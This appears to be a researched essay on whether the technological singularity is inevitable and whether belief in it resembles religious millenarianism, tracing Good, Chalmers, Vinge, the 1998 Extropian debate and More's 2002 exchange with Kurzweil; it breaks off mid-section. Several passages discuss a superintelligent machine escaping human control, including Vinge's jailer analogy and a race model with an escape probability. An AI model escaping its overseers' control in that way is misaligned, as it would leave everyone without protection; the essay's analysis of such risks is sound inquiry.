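# Is the technological singularity inevitable, and does belief in it work like a religion?

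## What the singularity is, and what "inevitable" and "secular eschatology" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983 and popularized it in a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By 2026, the heads of some AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

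Critics have long complained that believers treat this forecast as a certainty, and that their belief looks like religious faith with a machine in God's place. Some of this criticism came from transhumanists, who think people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In 2002 the transhumanist philosopher Max More warned Kurzweil that people who think the singularity is inevitable might wait for it to save them, as some Christians wait for the Rapture. Whether that warning was fair depends on what "singularity", "inevitable" and "like a religion" mean, and people on all sides have used these terms loosely.

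### Good's intelligence explosion

Most versions of the forecast rest on an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument then takes four steps:

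1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people do.
3. It could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same in turn.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote him. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

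In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises that can be disputed separately. The premises are that AI of at least human level will exist before long, that AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, will follow soon after, and that AI++, or superintelligence, will follow soon after that. AI++ would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the other two, a slower timetable than most advocates use.

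The step from AI+ to AI++ is based on Good's idea, and it depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps produce the next. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 49 generations, capability has grown more than a hundredfold. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Capability then levels off about 21% above where it started, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted that they would occur. He noted that a fairly small difference in design ability separates Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing of importance.

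A machine's self-improving ability might also fail to improve its other abilities. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that keeps getting better at programming without getting better at science, war or making peace. And the feedback loop may need more than better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. The last is the slowest because it requires building new factories. Good's four steps are valid enough as reasoning, but they don't establish how far or how fast the process would run, which is a question of fact.

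### Three meanings of "singularity"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mash three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He described a modest and a strong version of each idea.

*Accelerating change*, which he associates with Kurzweil, is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, the idea is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

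A *prediction horizon* is the point beyond which people can no longer forecast usefully. Yudkowsky calls it an "event horizon" and credits the idea to Vinge. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. In the same way, nobody can foresee what a mind much better than their own would do with the world.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky holds it too. In the strong version, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

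Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 is predicting a world shaped by superhuman minds, which is impossible if the strong horizon claim is true. They also assume that those minds will invent at the pace of human engineers.

The difference affects what anyone can call inevitable. If the smooth curve holds, it gives a reason to predict a date. The horizon gives no date, and anyone who thinks the future beyond it is unknowable can't consistently predict either paradise or catastrophe. Good's explosion concerns what follows once a sufficiently able machine exists, so predicting whether and when people will build one requires a separate argument.

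Yudkowsky also listed a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", to make fun of it. In this meaning, someone hears about the subject third-hand, misses all three ideas and concludes that some crazy nerds have a "geek religion" that expects an unspecified huge event. Elsewhere he suggested dropping the word "Singularity" because it had picked up unsavoury associations.

### Four claims inside "inevitable"

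A person who calls the singularity inevitable may be making any of these claims:

- It will happen whatever anyone does (unconditional inevitability).
- It will happen if research continues and no catastrophe intervenes (conditional inevitability).
- It will happen by a given date.
- It can turn out only one way, whether well or badly.

Bread dough shows how they differ. The dough will rise if the yeast is alive and nobody interferes, but someone could stop it by putting it in the freezer. A baker who is sure it will rise may still be wrong that it will be ready by noon, because the kitchen is cold. Once the dough has risen, it can still become either a good loaf or a burnt one.

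Chalmers gives one of the most careful arguments for a singularity, but he makes only the conditional claim. Each of his premises includes the words "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and forbid the research. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) about a talk in which Chalmers gave the argument, took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the claim would be trivially true. The published paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. If they lack that ability, or if returns diminish, the argument fails. Chalmers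 thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to go on.

People usually get from the conditional claim to the unconditional one by appealing to competition. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. If every rival reasons this way, research always continues and the condition always holds. But this is a forecast about what governments will choose, so it needs evidence from politics, which facts about computers or intelligence can't provide.

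Predicted dates for the singularity have a poor record. Good expected his machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 of a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030. A missed date logically refutes only the claim about the date, not the other three claims. This is also why sceptics grow suspicious when a forecaster moves the date but sounds just as certain.

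A writer can be nearly certain that the singularity will happen and still be unsure whether it will be good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people have designed a good enough machine, an explosion "will clearly occur", but that it may lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

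### What a secular eschatology would look like

Eschatology is teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgment and final salvation. In *Millenarianism*, the theologian Jayne Svenungsson classes apocalypticism as a kind of eschatology. Apocalypticism combines historical determinism with the conviction that the present age faces an imminent crisis and that good will triumph over evil. Millennialism, or millenarianism, is narrower. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, in which the martyrs reign with Christ for a thousand years, but scholars now use it for any expectation of an imminent, collective and total transformation of this world into a better one.

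Norman Cohn, the historian of medieval millennial movements, added that the change must be miraculous, brought about by supernatural agencies or with their help. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* loosens this to "superhuman" agencies, because some recent groups expect rescue by extraterrestrials who act within the laws of nature. A superintelligent machine could fit this looser definition but not Cohn's.

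The Rapture is a particular Protestant teaching about a sequence of events that do not depend on human effort. John Nelson Darby, who visited the United States seven times between 1859 and 1877, taught that Christ would lift his true followers into heaven just before a period of great suffering, and that they would later return with him to share in the thousand-year kingdom.

A secular eschatology has the same form as such beliefs but without God: a coming final event ends the present age and delivers people from its evils. Susannah Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, describes believers who see technology, rather than divine will, as what drives history. Five features make the comparison testable.

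| Feature | In belief in the Rapture | In a forecast about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent date | Christ will come soon | Superintelligence will come within years or decades |
| Total break | The present age ends and a different kind of existence begins | The rules of ordinary history stop applying |
| Rescuer | Christ | A machine that solves what people could not |
| Saved group | True followers, while others stay behind | Those who believe, prepare or live long enough |
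| End to death | Resurrection in a body that does not decay | A cure for ageing, or the transfer of minds to computers |

The first two of these features are weak evidence without the others, because epidemiologists and volcanologists also warn of great changes coming soon. A rescuer and a saved group are stronger evidence. According to the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, early studies of millennialism typically took collective salvation to mean the survival and vindication of a select group. A rescuer already appears in the abstract of Good's 1965 paper, which says that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", a joke about the stage god who arrives to resolve the plot. But Good's rescuer has to be built by people, and he thought they should build it soon.

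Inevitability is also part of the comparison, because Svenungsson's definition includes determinism. Crockford finds that believers in both the religious and the technological versions see the great transformation as the inevitable outcome of history's direction. A forecaster who says the singularity will come whatever anyone does shares this determinism with apocalyptic believers, but one who says only that it will come if research continues does not.

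Even if belief in the singularity matched religious belief in every respect, that would not show where it came from. After the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Löwith traced modern political utopias back to biblical hopes for history. According to Svenungsson, Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that such parallels, even if real, do not show that the older idea produced the newer one. James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, suggests that religious and technological hopes share a source in people's constant wish to radically transform their bodies and societies, which before the Enlightenment they could express only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice.

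### Three different charges

Calling belief in the singularity a religion can mean that the belief is false, that people hold it for bad reasons, or that it makes them passive. Each accusation needs different evidence. To show that the belief is false, a critic has to find a fault in the argument about machines, such as its assumption about returns. To show that people hold it for bad reasons, the critic has to look at what persuaded them and what they do when a predicted date passes. Someone who expects an eclipse on Tuesday because he dreamed of it has a bad reason, but the eclipse may still happen. To show that the belief makes people passive, the critic needs evidence of how they behave. Even a true belief held for excellent reasons can have that effect.

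Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, limits his criticism to people's reasons and conduct. He argues that thinking about risks to the whole species brings out deeper biases than thinking about handguns or nuclear power. These biases, he says, lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger and to take fatalistic or otherwise inappropriate stances toward reducing it. He wants to remove the biases so that people can estimate the risk soberly, which makes sense only if the risk might be real.

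Comparing belief in the singularity to religion does not by itself show that its believers are passive, because many millennial believers are active. *New Religious Movements* describes progressive millennialists, such as the Protestants of the Social Gospel movement, who thought they had to help build God's kingdom through social reform. It also describes prophets who announce a catastrophe that people can still avert if they change their ways. Christians have also disagreed with one another about waiting. Svenungsson notes that the theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who defended millennial hope, saw a danger in "fatalistic waiting" for a new heaven and earth. More's comparison was with the Rapture, which leaves people less to do than the other beliefs described here.

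### Max More and the Extropians

More knew the believers well. Many belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist circle that formed around him in California in the late 1980s. The group had an organisation, the Extropy Institute, and in the 1990s an email list where members argued about the technologies they hoped for. Crockford, writing in 2021, calls the group defunct. One member, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about safely. When the Extropians debated Vinge's essay in 1998, they mostly wanted the future he described but disagreed about whether it would arrive in the way he said.

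## Vernor Vinge's essay and the Extropians' debate of 1998

In 1998 the Extropians debated an essay that Vernor Vinge, a novelist who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, had presented in March 1993 at a symposium NASA helped to sponsor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) flatly predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He then asked whether anyone could avoid this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. His answer to the first question is narrower than the claim of inevitability it resembles, and he later spent a good deal of effort on the ways it might turn out to be wrong.

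### Four routes and one window of dates

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. The link between person and machine might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

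Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If any one of them is enough, all four must fail for the event not to happen. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of four failures would be one in sixteen. But Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In a 2003 note, included with the reprinted essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route depends on hardware too, though indirectly. A single obstacle in computing could therefore block all four.

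Vinge based his date on hardware too, by extending the "amazingly steady curve" along which computers had improved for decades. A friend, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and at the end of 2026 it has four years left.

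Alexander Chislenko, one of the transhumanists who answered the essay in 1998, distrusted this kind of forecast. He wrote that people had once plotted the growth of population, then of energy use, then of expansion into space, and each time had chosen a trend that was about to peak. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but replied that computing power still deserved special attention because it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. He could not say the same of other fashionable trends.

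Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests each design by whether the animal lives or dies. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals, and that all the previous human rules might be thrown out "in the blink of an eye".

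### "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will"

Vinge seriously considered that the singularity might be impossible. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Progress would then end, though the period would look like a golden age.

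Vinge argued that if superhuman machines are possible, people will build them. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", work would go on. Advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that passing a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He used the same reasoning against safety measures. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He concluded that the singularity is an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities in technology.

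Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable on one condition, that the machine was technically possible. Chalmers accepted that a decision to stop could defeat his own argument, but Vinge held that no such decision would last. He thought people could still choose how the singularity happened. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", although he admitted that nobody might know which nudge was the right one.

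### What competition has to do for the argument to work

Companies and politicians still make the argument from competition in 2026, so Vinge's early version is worth testing with a small calculation, which shows where it is strong. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build the machine, with the results for each scored as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
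| Government holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Government builds | 4 | 2 |

Building scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). Both therefore build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had built. If the real situation is like this, fear of being second is enough to prevent restraint, as Vinge thought.

The table leaves out the danger that Vinge stressed. He argued that nobody could confine such a machine. If you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, you would sooner or later talk your way out. Let *p* be the chance that the machine, whoever builds it, escapes control and leaves everyone with nothing. Building alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 from a mutual halt if *p* is more than a quarter. In that case, a government that trusts its rival to hold back should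 hold back too. A government that expects its rival to build still does better by building, since 2 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1 × (1 − *p*). There are therefore two stable outcomes, a race and a mutual halt, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

Governments in deadly fear are governments that think *p* is high. Vinge chose this case to show how strong competition is, but it is the case where competition alone does least to establish his conclusion. He also needs at least one of three things to be true: that rivals can't check on one another, that too many people can build the machine for any agreement to cover them all, or that leaders will refuse to believe in the danger until too late. Any of these may be true, but they are claims about inspection, cost and politics, and the essay has no evidence about them. In a 2005 talk, Vinge did say that nobody could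 ban secret military research, which is the kind of claim his argument needs.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who also commented in 1998, raised the example of nuclear weapons, which gives some support to both sides. The United States was first to have them and could not stop other countries from developing their own, as Vinge would have predicted. But the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread. Even a ban that fails in the end may hold for decades. The argument from competition doesn't limit how long the delay could be, so someone could accept it completely and still think 2030 is far too early.

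Vinge was less strict about this point in conversation than in the essay. When the novelist David Brin suggested in 1998 that people might retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration, Vinge supposed that such a world would have its ups and downs, and joked about the prospect of ten thousand years of old software. He did not say that competition ruled it out. He had also come to see competition as the worst way for the singularity to arrive. In his "grim little story", two nations race to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed wins for good, and take enormous risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

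### Vinge's doubts

In the 2003 notes, Vinge said that the original essay had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that computers might become as powerful as brains while programmers remained unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He summed this up in a half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Murphy's Counterpoint is that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

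A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If hardware ten times as powerful makes software one step better, hardware a million times as powerful makes it only six steps better. Exponential growth in hardware then produces only steady progress in software, and an intelligence explosion never starts. Vinge had already said in 1998 that he was not proposing this relationship as a true principle, and that it was a "bungle" as stated because he had no measure of how effective software is.

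Vinge said that if builders of large systems kept treating software as a branch of engineering, with every step specified, he would bet on Murphy's law and against a singularity. He thought a singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, and if the best systems of ten or fifteen years later were easiest to describe as animals. The large neural networks of the 2020s fit the second description much better, because developers train them on examples instead of specifying them line by line, so Vinge's favourite reason for doubt is weaker now than when he wrote it down.

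In 1998, however, Vinge took very seriously the possibility that there would be no Singularity. In a message to the Extropians' list on 15 September, he ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, meaning a transition to superhuman control within days or weeks, and imagined it emerging from great numbers of small networked devices. He ranked "no Singularity" second, because programmers might fail to manage complexity, so he did not regard the event as inevitable. He ranked gentler paths lower, such as people gradually merging their abilities with those of machines.

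In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals not to accept "a single grand projection" and offered four possible futures. In the first, computers fail everywhere at once. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers live with old code for ever. In the third, governments use networked chips to enforce the law everywhere. The fourth was the singularity, "the scenario I've been peddling for a long time". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon".

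That last phrase does not imply that the singularity will probably happen. If catastrophe had a 50% chance, the singularity 20% and three less dramatic futures 10% each, the singularity would be the most likely non-catastrophic scenario but would still probably not happen. Vinge gave no figures, so it is unclear how close these are to what he thought. He did consider catastrophe a real possibility, citing the astronomer Martin Rees on the number of ways in which civilisation could destroy itself, and he noted that the singularity might itself be a catastrophe.

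In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for a series on long-term thinking, Vinge described a future without the singularity, a period he called the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips disappears, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before chips reach a physical limit. By 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

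From there he sketched three longer futures. The great powers might return to threatening one another with nuclear destruction. People might reach a golden age with a smaller population, universal prosperity and thousands of years in which to catch up on missed inventions. Or civilisation might fall and recover again and again, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He advised working towards self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and insisting that any programme for sending people into space first make launches at least ten times cheaper. He still thought the singularity was more likely than any of these survivable futures. But he devoted a whole lecture to the possibility that it would not happen, and believers who wait for rescue don't usually plan for its failure to arrive.

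### Max More's two objections

The most sustained criticism came in the debate of 1998. The economist Robin Hanson organised it because he thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anything to be tested. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, but two of those invited, I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, did not. Vinge replied to each of the thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians' email list.

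More began by explaining the idea's appeal. It combines technological excitement, he wrote, "with the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and an idea that attractive needs examining. He then picked out two assumptions in Vinge's account and gave ordinary reasons for doubting each, rather than arguing that the idea was false because it resembled religion.

One assumption is that once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically. More had no doubt that people would achieve human-level AI at some point, but he doubted this next step. Speeding up a human-level mind is easy enough, but as Vinge had remarked, a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. A very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also need the cooperation of slower minds, and it would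 have to run experiments and wait for the results. A few such minds would make little difference to the world, and even millions working together would bring very rapid improvement but no break with the past.

More also saw no reason why these minds would be good at making better ones, even if they chose to spend their time on it. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. One AI may think faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up a problem and keep pace. More wrote that faster thinking would not matter much without fundamentally better ideas about what intelligence is. He granted that a superintelligence, once one existed, should find the next step easier, but he thought the big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

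This part of his case has a weakness, because human failure at self-improvement may show only how hard brains are to edit. Cognitive scientists can't change a connection in a colleague's brain and quickly test whether she has become cleverer, but an AI's designers, or the AI itself, can copy the program, alter the copy and test it. Dividing up the work also has limits, because some problems have to be solved one step after another, and a larger committee can't match a faster mind on those. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, added that the total power of computers might grow to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains. If the machines also had good methods for solving problems, he thought the world's ability to solve problems could plausibly grow by a similar factor.

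More was even less convinced by the other assumption, that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and all the old rules will cease to apply. He wrote that this view comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. Even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would have to operate in a world of people, firms and institutions. More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but he did not think he could then change the world single-handedly. A superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of others, and for the most part it would have to work at the pace of large, slow organisations. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) came first.

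He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had visibly risen only in the previous few years, once companies reorganised their work around the new machines. He thought the pace of change after superintelligence would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. A handful would barely speed up the economy. A closer union of people and machines, which he thought the most likely path, could spread quickly and so have a larger effect, but even this would only speed up change, not bring about a singularity. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

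To illustrate the argument about slow institutions, suppose a new drug takes ten years, with researchers spending two years thinking and eight running trials and waiting for approval. A mind that thinks infinitely fast saves two years. To save more, it has to shorten the trials, by choosing better candidates or by simulating the body well enough that fewer tests are needed. In his analogy with evolution, Vinge assumed that this can be done, since he treated progress as replacing real trials with simulated ones. Max More assumed that much of the work can't be simulated. Neither tried to measure how much, and the share probably differs a good deal between, say, mathematics and medicine.

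Vinge did not really answer the objection about speed. He referred More to the same analogy and said that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". Hanson, unsatisfied, wrote in *Singularity* (1998), a post to the list, that most thoughtful people would accept very strange descendants a billion years from now, but Vinge was claiming the same within a few years. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that there might not yet be enough computing power to show up in the figures. He also imagined a "social shear", in which laboratories produce ideas far faster than society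 can absorb them. Hanson pointed out that this had long been the normal condition of economic growth, which is close to More's reason for expecting a surge.

When Hanson pressed him for an exact claim, Vinge reduced his position to two sentences. He said that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than progress in the past. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing and would not defend them. Vinge's 1998 position was weaker than his earlier claim of inevitability, "if it can happen, it will".

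If More is right about a surge, the rescue that some people hoped for won't come all at once. Laws, habits, companies and the people who run them will continue to shape the result for years. In 1998 More was arguing only about speed, but he drew this lesson in 2002, when he warned Kurzweil about passive believers.

### Destiny, helplessness and the will of God

Vinge's essay contains much that a reader could call religious. It sets an imminent date for a total break with the past. He imagined willing slaves with a thousand times their owner's abilities, and with them a universe "filled with benevolent gods". He thought immortality was achievable, and he ended by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson, who used "God" to mean a mind that has grown too great for people to understand.

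Vinge promised salvation to nobody, and believers fare no better than anyone else in his account. He wrote that the new era could be "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility, perhaps not the scariest. Even in the kindest version, a mind that lives for thousands of years must keep growing or become like a repeating tape, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little sympathy for the person it started as. Of the five features that make a forecast resemble belief in the Rapture, his includes the date and the break without qualification. He hopes for the rescuer and the end to death but hedges both, and he describes no saved group.

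Sandberg gave the sharpest warning about what Vinge's readers might do with such material. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book about the singularity, which he called "the Spike", quoted the warning in his own comment. Sandberg had separated three ideas: the Transcension, in which people change into something completely different and unknowable; the Inflexion Point, where rapid progress passes its steepest moment and begins to slow; and the prediction horizon.

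Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of them because it is the most overwhelming. He wrote that people find it all too easy to give it "eschatological overtones, seeing it as Destiny", and that many then feel helpless because they take it to be all-powerful and inevitable. Discussions end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, which he compared to religious believers closing a question by saying that it is the will of God. His objection is to how the belief affects conduct and inquiry, so it would apply even if the Transcension were really going to happen.

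Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quotes an earlier post in which Sandberg complained that many Extropians saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself" and that it had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste agreed, and joked on the Extropians' list about "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity", a comparison that More made in earnest six years later.

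It is harder to establish whether the belief made people passive. Peter McCluskey, another list member, found the idea one of the most powerful motivators possible, because a sudden transition makes it easier to imagine one person changing the outcome from hostile machines to friendly ones. Sandberg (1996) guessed in reply that 95% of people would react in the opposite way. If told that one person could change the entire future, they would be frightened and ask their politicians to make sure it never happened. They would freeze because they had too much responsibility, whereas his later warning described people made passive by having none.

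The nearest thing to evidence that the idea of the singularity makes people passive is one anecdote. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, told the list about a professor who was working on more efficient chickens. After reading an essay of Yudkowsky's on the singularity, the professor said that perhaps he would retire, since his work would all be obsolete anyway. Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help to bring the singularity about, and after this brief conversation the professor decided not to retire. Yudkowsky had found it hard to believe that anyone could read about the singularity and then sit back, but he admitted that Sandberg had been right that the idea could lead to passivity.

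Sandberg (1997) answered by distinguishing passive optimism, the belief that things will improve and one can relax, from dynamic optimism, the belief that people can improve them. To avoid the passive kind, he suggested telling people that their choices affect which singularity they get, for instance one in which a small elite leaves everyone else behind or one in which many new kinds of beings flourish. Another member, Russell (1997), pointed out that if everyone stopped work to worship the singularity, there wouldn't be one. This refutes the claim that it will come whatever people do. It also makes waiting for the singularity odd in a way that waiting for the Rapture is not, because every one of Vinge's routes requires work by engineers or biologists, while the Rapture is supposed to need no human help.

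Hanson wrote that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many capable people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. Vinge had compared people facing posthuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they have no abstract thought at all, whereas people have language and general reasoning and could understand a good deal about a cleverer mind if someone explained it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also among the thirteen, pointed out that if the singularity were completely unknowable, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate the consequences of their actions.

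Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding, but said that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him. He added that if the transition was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" that people speculate about what would come after it. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

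Brin placed the subject in a long history of people hoping to reach a higher state. They had always sought it through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline, he wrote, and in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s, space colonies in the 1970s and, by the time he wrote, the expectation that encryption would set everyone free. He thought such enthusiasm often comes with contempt for ordinary society and a belief that clever outsiders can find salvation apart from it. Most of these disappointed their followers, which is a reason for caution about the next one. But each failed for its own reasons, none of which concerns machine intelligence.

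Brin nevertheless said he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity", since the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Taken alone, that is wishful thinking of the sort he had just described, but he also gave an argument. He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would either become much wiser or destroy themselves, unless they withdrew into a more traditional way of life. If they survived without withdrawing, they would have gone through some great change. But his "singularity" includes any shift to a higher and more knowledgeable society, with or without superhuman minds, which makes it much easier to believe in than Vinge's.

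The people who raised the worry about religion were mostly enthusiasts themselves. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. Broderick, who warned that the Spike called for "not reverence but hard thinking", also thought that science would deliver what religions had only preached. The movement also kept the criticism in print. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the contributions in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that More edited with Natasha Vita-More. The thirteen commentators may have been more careful than the rest of the list, where Sandberg had complained of finding worship. Yudkowsky, then the singularity's strongest advocate on the list, was the only commentator who wrote that nobody could avoid it.

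Vinge admitted to Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". For that reason, Yudkowsky's comment both moved him and made him suspicious. The comment claimed that the singularity was good and that it was close to inevitable. Vinge remarked that many of the most successful ideologies had persuaded people with this same pair of claims, whether or not they were true, and added that sometimes they are.

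## Max More's warning to Ray Kurzweil about passive believers, 2002

Four years after the Extropians' debate, Max More discussed the singularity again, this time with Ray Kurzweil, who would soon make the subject famous. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More answered four questions from Kurzweil, and the two then argued over his answers. Kurzweil published the exchange on his website on 26 February, while he was writing *The Singularity Is Near*. They agreed about a great deal. Both hoped that technology would conquer ageing and death, and by the end Kurzweil reckoned that their best guesses for the date of the singularity were perhaps five years apart. More gave his warning about believers in a postscript to one of his answers.

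More had felt the longing he was about to describe. He said, with some embarrassment, that he had been interested in "psychic stuff" in his early teens. As he learned more science, he gave that up, along with any traditional religious views. With "those paths to any form of transcendence closed", he decided that people could pass beyond human limits only through science and technology.

### A Surge that people have to bring about

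In 1998 More had said he expected a Surge, not a Singularity. By 2002 he treated the Surge as one of three things "Singularity" can mean. The other two were a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion that leaves people behind, a version he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the Surge, change is very fast by historical standards but continuous, and people become posthuman in stages and at different times. He thought people would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

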